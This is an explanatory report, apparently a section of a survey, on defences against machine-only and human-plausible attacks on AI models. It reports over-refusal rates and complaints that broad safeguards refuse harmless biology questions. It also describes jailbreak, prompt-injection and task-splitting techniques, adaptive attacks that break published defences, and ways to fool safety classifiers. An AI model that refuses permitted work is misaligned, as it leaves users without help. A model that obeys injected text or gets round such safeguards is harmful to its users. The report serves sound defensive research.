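A better study would start with a random sample of everything a system received, including inputs nobody had flagged. It would keep the exact files, since a transcript or description can lose the part that matters. The researchers would also plant known attacks in the sample to measure what share the investigators recognise.

That share determines how much a failure to find anything is worth. Suppose investigators examine n inputs, a fraction s of all inputs are machine-only attacks, and investigators recognise a fraction d of those. The chance that they find none is:

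(1 − s × d)^n

If investigators find no gradient attacks among n inputs, they can be about 95% confident that the share of such attacks, s, is below 3 / (n × d), where d is the fraction of these attacks they would recognise. With 100 inputs and perfect recognition, the limit is 3%. If they recognise only one attack in ten, it rises to 30%. Even if the 100 phishing pages had been a random sample, the team could have ruled out frequent gradient attacks only if it was good at recognising them.

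Investigators can test a suspicious file by changing it slightly, such as by compressing it, and checking whether the model's answer changes. A single test would miss many altered files, since most of Han and colleagues' altered pictures still fooled the model after compression. Investigators would need to try several changes and compare the results with those for untouched pictures.

Reports from recipients can help when the attack has to end with something a person sees. *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* used 1,551 malicious messages that recipients reported after the messages had passed every security layer at five companies. Because these messages all got past the filters, the collection could include an email with a logo altered at the pixel level, which an analyst could test for afterwards, but it would miss any message that every recipient believed. The method also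 wouldn't work for an agent that reads web pages on its own, where there may be no recipient to report anything.

The most direct evidence would come from the attackers' own tools. A program that searches for adversarial changes is easy to recognise on a seized computer or in a criminal marketplace, even if nobody can see the changes it makes. AI companies already have some of this evidence, because some criminals ask their models to write such tools. If investigators examined many toolkits and found hidden text and lists of pretexts but no search programs, that would be much better evidence that attackers don't use them than a lack of reported incidents. Apruzzese and colleagues called for research on the forensics of adversarial examples for this reason, and conceded that real attackers may be computing gradients even though nobody can prove it.

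## Which defences stop machine-only inputs?

No defence tested so far reliably stops small changes to images or sound. Training a model against such attacks helps most, but the best image classifier on the most common test still gets about a quarter of attacked images wrong. Cleaning the input can work well against an attacker who doesn't expect it. Hidden text is probably easier to defend against, because a program can delete it or show it to the user.

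### Training against the attack

Adversarial training shows a model attacked inputs while it is still learning. The developer's problem then contains the attacker's:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and the average runs over the training images x and their labels y. The inner part is the attacker's usual search, and the outer part is the developer's search for parameters that keep the loss low despite the attack. In practice, the developer runs a short projected gradient descent on each batch of images, then updates the model on the altered images with their correct labels. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the usual ten-step search makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation.

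Researchers judge a defence by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still labels correctly under attack. The public leaderboard RobustBench measures it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, a normally trained classifier labels 94.78% of ordinary images correctly and none of the attacked ones. The best adversarially trained model, by Bartoldson and colleagues, labels 93.68% of ordinary images and 73.71% of attacked ones correctly.

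| Test images | Budget (levels out of 255) | Ordinary accuracy of the most robust model | Its accuracy under attack | Average loss of ordinary accuracy from adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 | 75.2% | 42.7% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

The ImageNet accuracies and the last column come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compared 186 adversarially trained models with normally trained ones. The last column includes only models for which Bunzel found the accuracy of the same network after normal training. It averages over models going back to 2018, so it probably overstates the loss of accuracy for the newest ones.

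On CIFAR-10, the leaderboard alone understates the loss of accuracy. It shows a gap of about one percentage point, but its normally trained classifier is a much smaller network than the one Bartoldson and colleagues trained, and they also used 300 million artificial training images. The best normally trained CIFAR-10 model that Bunzel found classifies 99.5% of images correctly.

The ImageNet score under attack may be slightly too high. It comes from a model that uses a technique called MeanSparse, and stronger attacks later lowered the scores of MeanSparse models on the CIFAR tests by 2 to 3 points.

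Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that larger models and more data would raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 only to about 90%. Reaching that level with the methods of 2024 would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading processors. In a small study, they also showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that people would classify about 90% of all attacked images correctly. In the remaining 10% or so, the attack had changed what the picture seemed to show, as with one horse that no longer looked like a horse.

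These pictures are tiny, so a change of 8 levels can matter more than it would in a large photograph. But the result also suggests that adversarial training changes which kinds of attack work. Attackers increasingly have to make changes people can see, and some of the remaining errors barely count as errors.

Adversarial training gives much less protection against changes it didn't prepare the model for. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that training with an L-infinity budget gives only limited protection when an attacker measures the change differently. An attacker can also ignore the budget, as Gilmer and colleagues did with handwritten digits. Reznik and colleagues tested four classifiers that had all been adversarially trained with a budget of 4 levels. The team's search still found pictures that divided the classifiers,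 without using their gradients. Eight runs for each combination of classifiers and labels were enough to produce 991 of the 1,008 pictures.

The method also works on sound. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* presents ROSETok, a replacement for the part of a speech model that converts sound into tokens. It was trained on about 97,000 hours of speech with random noise added, then on 2,000 attacked recordings. In a test of understanding spoken commands, it scored 92.7 on clean speech and 77.9 on attacked speech. A competing tokenizer designed to withstand noise scored 96.7 and 35.0, so its resistance to random noise didn't protect it against a deliberate attack.

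However, that test used the same kind of attack that ROSETok was trained on, and the attack was built on other models. An attacker who included ROSETok in the search would probably do better.

### A guarantee within a small radius

Robust accuracy measures only how a model did against the attacks somebody tried. Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee that covers every change up to a certain size. The defender makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, and returns the model's most common answer. A small change to the input shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one and the vote can't change much.

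If a share p of all possible noisy copies gets the winning answer, and p is more than half, the answer can't change within an L2 distance of:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area under the curve to its left. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and the model answers "panda" for 90% of the copies. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so R is 0.64. No change with an L2 norm below 0.64 can change the final answer from "panda".

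Within this radius, an attacker could change one colour value by 163 levels out of 255 without affecting the answer, but a change spread evenly across all 150,528 values in an image of 224 by 224 pixels would reach the limit at only 0.42 levels each. An attack that changes every value by 8 levels has an L2 norm of about 12, which is 19 times the radius. The attack might still fail, but the guarantee doesn't cover it. The guarantee also ensures only that the answer stays the same, so a model that was wrong about the original picture stays wrong.

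The defender can't test every possible copy, so they have to use a cautious estimate of p. If 100 copies all get the same answer, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p is above 93.3%, which makes the radius 0.75. With 100,000 matching answers, the radius grows to 1.9. *RRISE* (2026) reports that the original 2019 method used up to 100,000 copies per picture and needed more than 1,500 hours of processor time for 50,000 pictures, or nearly two minutes each. *RRISE* instead trains a second network to predict the vote and calibrates its predictions so that the radius holds with high probability.

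The model also has to label noisy pictures correctly. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares methods on CIFAR-10 by certified accuracy, the share of pictures that a model labels correctly with a guarantee that changes up to a given size won't alter the label. It measures size by the sum of all the changes rather than by the L2 norm. Older methods scored around 10%, about the same as guessing, when the model was trained without noise. After training with noise, the best of them certified 69.8% of pictures at a radius of 0.5 but only 29.2% at a radius of 3.

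The paper's own method reaches 86.1% and 81.0% and runs nearly ten times as fast. It calculates the effect of the noise by treating the network as linear near each input. Networks are only roughly linear, so the strength of the guarantee depends on how well the method accounts for the error in this approximation.

### Cleaning the signal

A defender who can't retrain the model can change what reaches it. Small perturbations often depend on fine detail that people barely notice, and several ordinary operations remove such detail:

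- Compression, as in JPEG or MP3 files, stores fine detail less precisely or drops it.
- Filtering removes certain frequencies from sound, or blurs an image slightly.
- Resampling converts a recording to fewer samples per second and back again, which loses the fastest variations.
- Added noise partly drowns out the attacker's pattern.
- Diffusion-based cleaning adds noise and then uses a generative model to remove it. The model has learned what ordinary speech or pictures are like, so it tends to replace the attacker's pattern with something more typical.

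Travers and colleagues tested a filter on a system that identifies speakers. They adapted an earlier attack that puts its changes between 7 and 8 kHz, where people hear less well. After 1,000 rounds, the attack had reduced the system's accuracy to 31.3%. Removing everything above 7 kHz raised it to 79.3%, and a cut-off of 6.5 kHz raised it to 92%. Real audio equipment already weakens frequencies above about 7 kHz at this recording quality, so filtering them out loses little.

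But the attack had put its changes in almost exactly the band the filter removes. An attacker who knows about the filter can use lower frequencies, which the system needs to recognise a voice. The change may then be easier to hear, so the filter still makes the attacker's task harder when somebody is listening.

*Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* tested cleaning against an attack that spreads its changes more widely. The table shows the word error rate of VibeVoice-ASR, a recent speech recogniser. The rate can exceed 100% because a recogniser can add words that nobody said.

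| Treatment | Attacked speech | Speech with random noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 103.9% | 3.9% |
| Diffusion-based cleaning (AudioPure) | 21.6% | 8.7% |
| Noise removal (DeepFilterNet3) | 37.8% | 1.1% |
| Resampling | 55.8% | 5.3% |
| Band filter | 71.1% | 20.3% |
| Coarser rounding of the samples | 73.4% | 3.0% |
| Change of speed | 89.9% | 57.5% |

Diffusion-based cleaning helped most, but the recogniser still got about 20% of words wrong, compared with 1.4% for clean speech. The cleaning also more than doubled the errors on speech that contained only random noise. Noise removal is the better choice if attacks are rare, because it improved ordinary noisy recordings. The attacker in this test hadn't planned for any of these defences, so a better-prepared attacker would probably cause more errors.

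Travers and colleagues also suggest checking whether a signal could have come from a real sound. Many voice systems convert sound into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is over time. Some phone apps might create the spectrogram themselves and send only that to a server, which would let an attacker alter it directly. In one system, the spectrogram should have two matching halves, and attacks that altered it directly broke the match, which one line of code could detect. An attacker who knows about the check can keep the halves equal, but this requires a larger change and more computation.

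Signal checks are most useful when the attacker can't inspect the system, because an attacker with white-box access can plan for them. Travers and colleagues added a penalty to their search for changes to the spectrogram. For the same drop in accuracy, to 40%, the penalty halved the change to the spectrogram and made the change to the sound only 1.25 times as large. It didn't help an attacker who had to build the attack on a substitute system. Even without the penalty, such attacks needed changes 10 to 100 times as large as those of an attacker with full access.

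### Why earlier defences failed

Many published defences stopped the standard attack without making the model much more robust. That attack follows the model's gradient to find adversarial inputs, and the defences had only made the gradient useless. Those inputs still existed, and an attacker who knew the defence could find them another way.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks completely broke six of these, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and partly broke the seventh, reducing its accuracy to 55%. All the attacks stayed within the perturbation budgets the defences claimed to withstand.

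Some of these defences cleaned the input with a step that has no usable gradient, such as rounding. Athalye and colleagues got around this by running the step as normal but calculating the gradient as if it had left the input unchanged. This works because cleaning is supposed to leave an ordinary input almost unchanged. Other defences made random changes to each input. The attacker can average the gradient over many random changes to look for a perturbation that still works under most of them.

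The same two methods apply in principle to every treatment in the table of speech results. Sadasivan and colleagues used a similar approach to tune their noise so that it still worked when played through a loudspeaker in a room.

Adversarial training was the clearest exception. Athalye and colleagues reduced the leading version's accuracy under attack to 47% on CIFAR-10 but found no hidden weakness in it. RobustBench now lists that method at 44%, so years of better attacks have lowered its accuracy by only about three more points.

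Automatic tests can still miss a defence's weakness. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, put a small noise-removing network in front of an adversarially trained classifier and trained it very briefly. Their defence used three such models, picking one at random for each answer. On CIFAR-10, it scored 90.8% under AutoAttack, far above the leaderboard's best, but 18.2% under an attack designed for it.

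Boytsov and colleagues used the defence to show that a high score on a standard test can mean very little, not to recommend it. RobustBench doesn't accept models that answer at random, but a company could run AutoAttack on its own product and believe the result. AutoAttack displays a warning when a model answers at random, but the team found the warning easy to miss.

Developers can check for several warning signs, listed by Athalye and colleagues, that the attack used to test a defence may be flawed. For example, random guessing might find errors that the gradient search missed, or the attack might succeed no more often when it is allowed to change the input much more. With no limit on the change, any attack should eventually reach a 100% success rate. If it doesn't, the attack is probably at fault, and the defence may be much weaker than it looks.

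### Closing hidden channels

Hidden-channel inputs are a different problem because the part that affects the model is ordinary language. A program can find that text without predicting how the model will react.

The simplest defence against invisible characters is to delete them before the text reaches the model. Deleting all of them would damage some legitimate text, because many emoji need an invisible character to display properly and Persian uses one inside ordinary words. A filter can instead keep these characters only where they have a normal use. For example, it could keep one variation selector after an emoji and delete the thousand or so that Gao and colleagues added to each question. Lookalike letters need another rule, such as flagging a word that mixes Latin and Cyrillic.

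White text on a white page contains only normal characters, so a character filter won't find it. A program could compare the colour of the text with its background, but an attacker could instead make the text tiny or place it outside the visible page. A more general solution is to show the person and the model the same content. The assistant could read a picture of the page as displayed, or the user could see the full text the assistant received. Trail of Bits' advice to show users the shrunken picture applies the same principle.

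An ordinary software filter acts too late to block an ultrasonic command, because the microphone has already turned the signal into audible speech. Playing the recording back would reveal the command, but few people would want to listen to everything their assistant had recorded. A microphone that doesn't convert ultrasound into speech would protect people even when they aren't paying attention.

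Hidden text may be the easiest class of machine-only input to stop because the attacker has little room to adapt. If the assistant deletes the hidden text or shows it to the user, the attacker has to find another hiding place or write the text where people can see it, whereas an attacker who faces a noise filter can search for a change that survives it. Showing the user everything would work much less well for an altered photograph, because the user already sees the altered pixels and can't tell what they do.

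Text can be hidden in many places, and a product that reads emails, web pages and documents has to handle each format separately. Showing the text to the user also helps only if somebody reads and understands it. In SafeBreach's attack, Gemini asked its question about the window openly, but in Chinese. For an agent that works unattended, deleting hidden text is more useful than displaying it.

### Detecting what gets through

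A defender can also try to detect attacks without changing the input. A perplexity filter detects gibberish text until the attacker adapts to it. Chen and colleagues tested several ways of detecting AudioHijack, their attack that sounds like an echo.

One approach distorts a recording and checks whether the model's response changes much, since a carefully tuned attack should be more fragile than ordinary speech. Rounding, resampling, filtering and a method that rebuilds speech from a simple model of the voice all scored below 0.6. The score is the probability that the detector rates a random attacked recording as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Hiding some of the audio tokens from the model worked better, scoring 0.71 to 0.85. But when the detector was set to miss attacks and flag ordinary recordings at equal rates, it still misjudged 21% to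 36% of recordings.

Defences that relied on the model itself also didn't work well. A prompt that warned the model about injected instructions and gave examples reduced the attack's success rate by less than 7 percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour. When the model had to check whether its own answer matched the user's request, it caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of ordinary answers. This check was better at catching openly malicious behaviour, but it almost never caught attacks that made the model refuse a request or say that it couldn't hear the recording.

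The best detector checked inside the model for the extra attention that AudioHijack draws to the recording. It was a simple classifier trained on the difference between attention to the recording and attention to the user's request throughout the network. It found 93% of the attacks (recall of 0.93), and 98% of the recordings it flagged were attacks (precision of 0.98).

An attacker who knew about the detector shifted the model's attention less strongly. The detector's precision fell to 0.90 and its recall to 0.69, so it missed almost a third of the attacks. The attack's success rate fell by at most 10 percentage points.

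A detector with high precision in a test can still raise mostly false alarms in everyday use if attacks are rare. If half the test recordings were attacks, the original figures would mean that the detector flagged about 1.9% of ordinary recordings. At those rates, if only 100 of 100,000 recordings in a real service were attacks, it would catch 93 of them and raise about 1,900 false alarms, so about one alarm in twenty would be genuine. A provider could respond to an alarm by asking the user to confirm before the assistant sends an email, but blocking every flagged recording would annoy a lot of people.

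### Harmful requests in plain words

None of these methods is designed to stop someone who simply asks for something harmful, or who tells the model a story that makes the request seem acceptable. Adversarial training of this kind teaches a model to give the same answer when an input changes slightly. A persuasive story isn't a slightly changed version of a harmless input, and if the model gives a harmful answer to it, the training only makes that answer more consistent. Smoothing has the same limitation, because it guarantees that small changes to the input won't change the answer, even if that answer is harmful.

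Cleaning is meant to preserve whatever people can understand, so a good noise filter will make a spoken request for harmful instructions clearer. Deleting invisible characters leaves the visible words in place. AudioHijack's detector checks for an unusual pattern of attention, which a user doesn't need to cause when openly asking for something harmful. Classifiers that check the content of requests and answers, and limits on what an agent may do, are better suited to human-plausible inputs.

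## Which defences stop human-plausible inputs?

Safety training and classifiers now stop most harmful requests made in plain language, and the latest versions rarely refuse harmless ones. They still fail against some attackers who keep trying or who split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. For agents, limits on what the model may do are more dependable, because they apply even after an attack has changed the model's behaviour.

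### Why there is nothing odd to find

Filters for machine-only inputs look for something that ordinary inputs don't contain, such as a very unlikely run of words or an invisible character. A human-plausible input may have no such feature. A nurse and a poisoner can ask about the lethal dose of a medicine in the same words, so no program can tell from the message alone which of them sent it. If one in 1,000 people who ask is a poisoner, a filter that blocks the question refuses 999 harmless people for every poisoner.

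A defence therefore needs other evidence, such as how much harm an answer could do, what else the person has asked, or what an agent is about to do. Developers have to measure both how many harmful requests get through and how many harmless ones the defence refuses, because a model that refused everything would let no harmful requests through.

### Training the model to refuse

In safety training, developers reward a model for declining harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results for single messages in seven languages, tested without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products.

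| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, no system prompt | With the system prompt of Anthropic's chat service | Harmless requests refused, no system prompt | With the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.7% | 99.5% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.3% | 98.5% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 99.2% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

The system prompt made the models safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports that system prompts mainly change how readily a model refuses, and have less effect on how well it separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic's figures fit this. A standard measure of separation is:

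d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

Here H is the share of harmful requests that the model handles safely, F is the share of harmless requests it refuses, and Φ⁻¹ is the same function as in randomised smoothing. The system prompt changed d′ from 4.9 to 4.8 for Opus 5 and from 4.4 to 4.6 for Sonnet 5, so most of the gain in safety came from extra caution. The written instruction that Feng and colleagues gave to audio models had the same drawback, but much more severely.

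Attackers succeed more often when they approach a harmful subject gradually. On child safety, Fable 5.1 without a system prompt handled 99.9% of single harmful requests safely, but behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of longer conversations in which a simulated user steered it towards harm. With the system prompt, it behaved appropriately throughout 100% of the longer conversations. Anthropic's reviewers also found the model slightly more willing than its predecessor to speak as an extremist when the user described this as an academic or historical exercise.

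A model can sometimes resist such a pretext by checking how its answer could be used. When a user asked for a scene in a novel with a deceptive phone call about polling places, Fable 5.1 wrote the scene but left out the caller's script, because the script would work just as well in a real call.

In agents, too, more helpfulness can come with less caution. As a coding agent, Fable 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of permitted security requests, while Opus 5 refused only 83.6% and helped with 99.7%. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, that newer model helped with permitted security tasks most often of the models compared and refused malicious ones least often.

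### Checking the conversation with a second model

A classifier separate from the model that answers can check a conversation. Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. NeuronFeed reports Anthropic's finding that the first version, from 2025, cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic later said that this version increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. Testers found one universal jailbreak, a single method that works across most forbidden questions on a subject.

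*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in that version, which checked the user's request and the model's answer separately. An attacker could scatter pieces of a harmful request through a long, innocent text. They could also get the model to answer in code words, which looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the request.

These tricks can also worsen the answers the attacker gets. When the team put difficult science questions to Claude Opus 4 through two attacks that used these tricks, its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. Other attacks might reduce the model's performance less, so the team didn't rely on this effect.

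Instead, the new system reads the answer together with the request while the model is still writing. Running a large classifier on everything would be expensive, so a much cheaper check comes first:

1. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's internal activity, gives each token a score for how harmful the exchange seems.
2. The system averages recent scores, so that one odd word doesn't set it off.
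3. If the average passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the exchange. This happens for about 5.5% of traffic.
4. The system combines the two scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, and decides whether to block the answer.

The probe adds almost no compute because it uses activations the model has already calculated. It also tends to make different mistakes from the classifier, so the two together did better than either alone.

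Cunningham and colleagues tested each version by inviting people to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They recorded a serious weakness when a single attack got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Attack queries | Serious weaknesses found | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Share of real traffic refused |
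|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One check of the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The older system added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, while the newest adds less than 1%. The evidence that the newest system is also the hardest to break is weaker. At the older system's rate, testers would have found about four weaknesses in 198,000 queries, but they would find one or none by chance about one time in nine. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, in which testers found 8 weaknesses, compared with about 19 expected at the older rate.

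No tester in this programme found a universal jailbreak for the newest version in about 1,700 hours. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Requests about weapons of mass destruction are easier for a classifier to screen, because few people have an innocent reason to ask for detailed instructions. Computer security is harder, since defenders and criminals look for the same flaws. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 after apparently learning of a way around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the demonstration of this workaround found only a few minor, known flaws. It also acknowledges that many users considered the safeguards too broad, and suggests that no model can yet resist every jailbreak.

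Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one. Wrongful refusals are also easier to notice than the average rates suggest, because they mostly affect people in particular professions. thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complains that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent users to an older model.

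### Requests that are harmless one at a time

A classifier that works perfectly on each conversation can still miss a task that the attacker has split up. Trajectory Labs, a company that tested Fable 5.1 for Anthropic, spent about 74 hours and 6,500 requests trying to make the model reproduce attacks on known software flaws. The safeguards blocked requests that stated this aim. In ten sessions, the testers got further by asking for pieces that Anthropic's rules allow, such as a fix for the flaw or a general explanation of it. Four of those sessions ended in a working attack, but only with critical steps supplied by a second, weaker model.

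A provider can look for such a pattern across an account's conversations. This can expose fraud that no single chat reveals, as with the fake dating apps that used Claude. However, the provider usually acts after some of the harm has happened, and it has to keep records. thezvi notes that Fable users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. An attacker can also spread the work over several accounts or companies, as Trajectory Labs did with its second model.

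Providers can also check who the customer is. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model with two levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations in security or biomedical research can apply for the less restricted Mythos. Applying would let the nurse's employer show who it is, which a single question can't do. Neither company records nor public tests show how many attackers these checks stop, and a criminal may steal an approved customer's login.

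### Ranking instructions by source

Defenders against prompt injection can also use an instruction's source as a clue. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) describes an instruction hierarchy as a rule for which instruction a model follows when two conflict. The developer's system prompt comes first, then the user's instructions, then material such as web pages and emails. If a user asks for a summary of an email that contains a request to forward the inbox, the model should write the summary and ignore the request, however politely the attacker worded it.

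Developers teach this with examples of conflicting instructions. *IH-Challenge* (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on conflicts that a program could grade, and the trained model also resisted prompt injections better. Protections added around the model mostly stopped helping after this training, and some made it less robust. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends also training models to reason explicitly about such conflicts before they act.

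Training a model to rank instructions doesn't guarantee that it will follow the ranking. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) lists three ways a reasoning model can fail: it may overlook an instruction, rank two instructions wrongly, or reason correctly but still write an answer that breaks the rule. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that a model can give a low-priority request too much weight internally, even after training.

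Ranking also depends on the attack looking like an instruction. The bill that fooled GPT-5 in Hofer and colleagues' tests didn't conflict with anything the user had asked for.

### How often injections still work

Gray Swan, a security company, collected 1,804 prompt injections from public contests and tested them on newer models. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. For other companies' models, the lowest success rate with 15 attempts was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most rates were between 24% and 53%. A year earlier, rates were far higher even for the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

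Results on a fixed list of attacks depend on which attacks are in the list. The Decoder reports an attack success rate of 2.0% against Opus 5 after 15 attempts in Gray Swan's test. Anthropic's September report gives 4.8% for the same model, probably because that version of the test included 670 more attacks.

An attacker that learns from practice does even better. In another test, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models on 40 coding tasks, then gave it 200 attempts at each task against newer models. Anthropic ran the models with and without probes that check incoming material for injected instructions.

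| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Tasks broken at least once, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Tasks broken at least once, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

With probes, Fable 5.1 resisted all 200 attempts on 22 tasks. If every attempt had the same independent 2.05% chance of success, 200 attempts would have broken nearly every task, so the details of the task matter a great deal. The test favoured the attacker, who could practise on the same tasks. A criminal usually doesn't know how a victim has set up an agent, and someone may notice 200 attempts.

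An attack's success also depends on what the agent controls. VentureBeat reports that one attack never worked on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the agent operated a screen, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. None of these tests separates injections that a person could read from hidden ones.

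### Twelve defences that looked secure

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, showed that fixed tests can make defences look much stronger than they are. It examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence raised most of those rates above 90%. The rate for Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of four detectors still let through 71% of attacks.

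More than 500 people also competed to break the defences. In a selected set of cases, they succeeded every time between them, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. This compares a crowd with a single program, so it doesn't show that a typical person would beat the program. But a company that tests its product only with automated tools will probably miss attacks that people can find.

The detectors failed largely because the successful injections often looked like ordinary business text. A detector strict enough to flag them would also flag many genuine documents. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against careless attackers. Their result is a reason to distrust weak tests, but it doesn't show that every classifier fails, because they didn't test Constitutional Classifiers.

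Nasr and colleagues also describe gradient-based attacks on text as "still unreliable". This is compatible with Boreiko and colleagues' finding that searching for tokens beat fluent attacks on older open models, because the best attack in that study didn't use gradients and relied partly on a readable template. The study's fluent attacks also came from an older language model, and no people took part. Nasr and colleagues had better tools for writing fluent text, and attacked purpose-built defences instead of small models with at most a perplexity filter.

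Gradient-based token search is unreliable, but it can still be useful. Nasr and colleagues' gradient attack beat one of the 12 defences 96% of the time. Searching for tokens makes sense against a small open model, but a skilled person or a strong language model is usually the better choice against a newer or better defended system.

### Limiting what a deceived model can do

A developer who assumes that some attacks will succeed can limit the damage by restricting what an agent can do. An agent with no tool for sending email can't send email, whether the attacker used a polite note, a string of gibberish or an altered picture. The restriction works against both human-plausible and machine-only inputs because it applies to the agent's actions, and the program that enforces it never has to interpret the input.

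Anthropic points out that any agent is exposed if it can both read private data and act for the user. A developer can often remove one of those abilities. An agent that summarises an inbox needs to read email but not to send it, and an agent that compares prices online needs no access to the inbox. An assistant that can't send anything is less convenient, since it leaves more work to the user.

When a task needs both abilities, the developer can separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. In one design, one model receives only the user's request and plans the steps. A second model, which has no tools, reads the web page or email and returns only a value in a fixed form, such as a date or a price. Ordinary software then carries out the plan. A request on the page for the user's files can't add a step, because the planning model never reads the page.

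In that design, the attacker can still supply a false value. A bill with the wrong account number would produce a correct plan but send the payment to a criminal. An altered product picture could make the second model return the wrong item. The developer needs a further rule for such cases, such as letting the agent pay only accounts the user has paid before.

Another defence checks each action just before it happens. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, combines the probes on incoming material with a classifier that blocks dangerous uses of tools. If each layer independently missed 10% of attacks, both would miss 1%. But a good pretext might get past both, because an action that seems reasonable to the agent may also seem reasonable to a classifier that sees the same context.

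The developer can also have the agent ask the user to confirm an action, which interrupted many of Chen and colleagues' attempts to email out a user's calendar. Confirmation works well there because a user who asked for a meeting transcript can easily see that an email to a stranger is wrong.

User confirmation works much less well when the attack is plausible to people. A user who wants to pay a bill expects to be asked about a payment, and may approve the wrong account number as readily as the model did. A user who believes their session has expired will agree to sign in again. Users may also say "yes" to a question they don't understand, as in SafeBreach's attack. People who have to approve dozens of harmless actions a day may stop reading the questions.

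A better confirmation gives the user information that the attacker didn't write. Ordinary software could compare the account number with earlier payments and warn that the supplier's details have changed, instead of letting the model describe the payment using wording from the bill. For a large sum, a clerk could call the supplier on a phone number already on file.

### Does protection against one kind help with the other?

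Defences built for machine-only inputs do little against a persuasive story. For example, Boreiko and colleagues' perplexity filter did not change the success rate of PAIR, an attack that uses fluent prompts.

Safety training can't help a model that has misperceived its input, as the image generators did in Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues' tests. Ranking instructions by source can fail for a similar reason. In Chen and colleagues' attack, the attacker's instruction first appears in the model's own reply, so nothing marks it as having come from a recording.

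A defence against one class of input can create an opening for the other. A classifier that checks requests for harmful meaning is itself a neural network, so gibberish may fool it where a person would see the harm at once. The agents in *Claudini* used the parameters of an open OpenAI classifier to fool it this way. Providers can make this harder by keeping their classifiers private, and an attacker facing Cunningham and colleagues' system has to fool a probe and a classifier at the same time.

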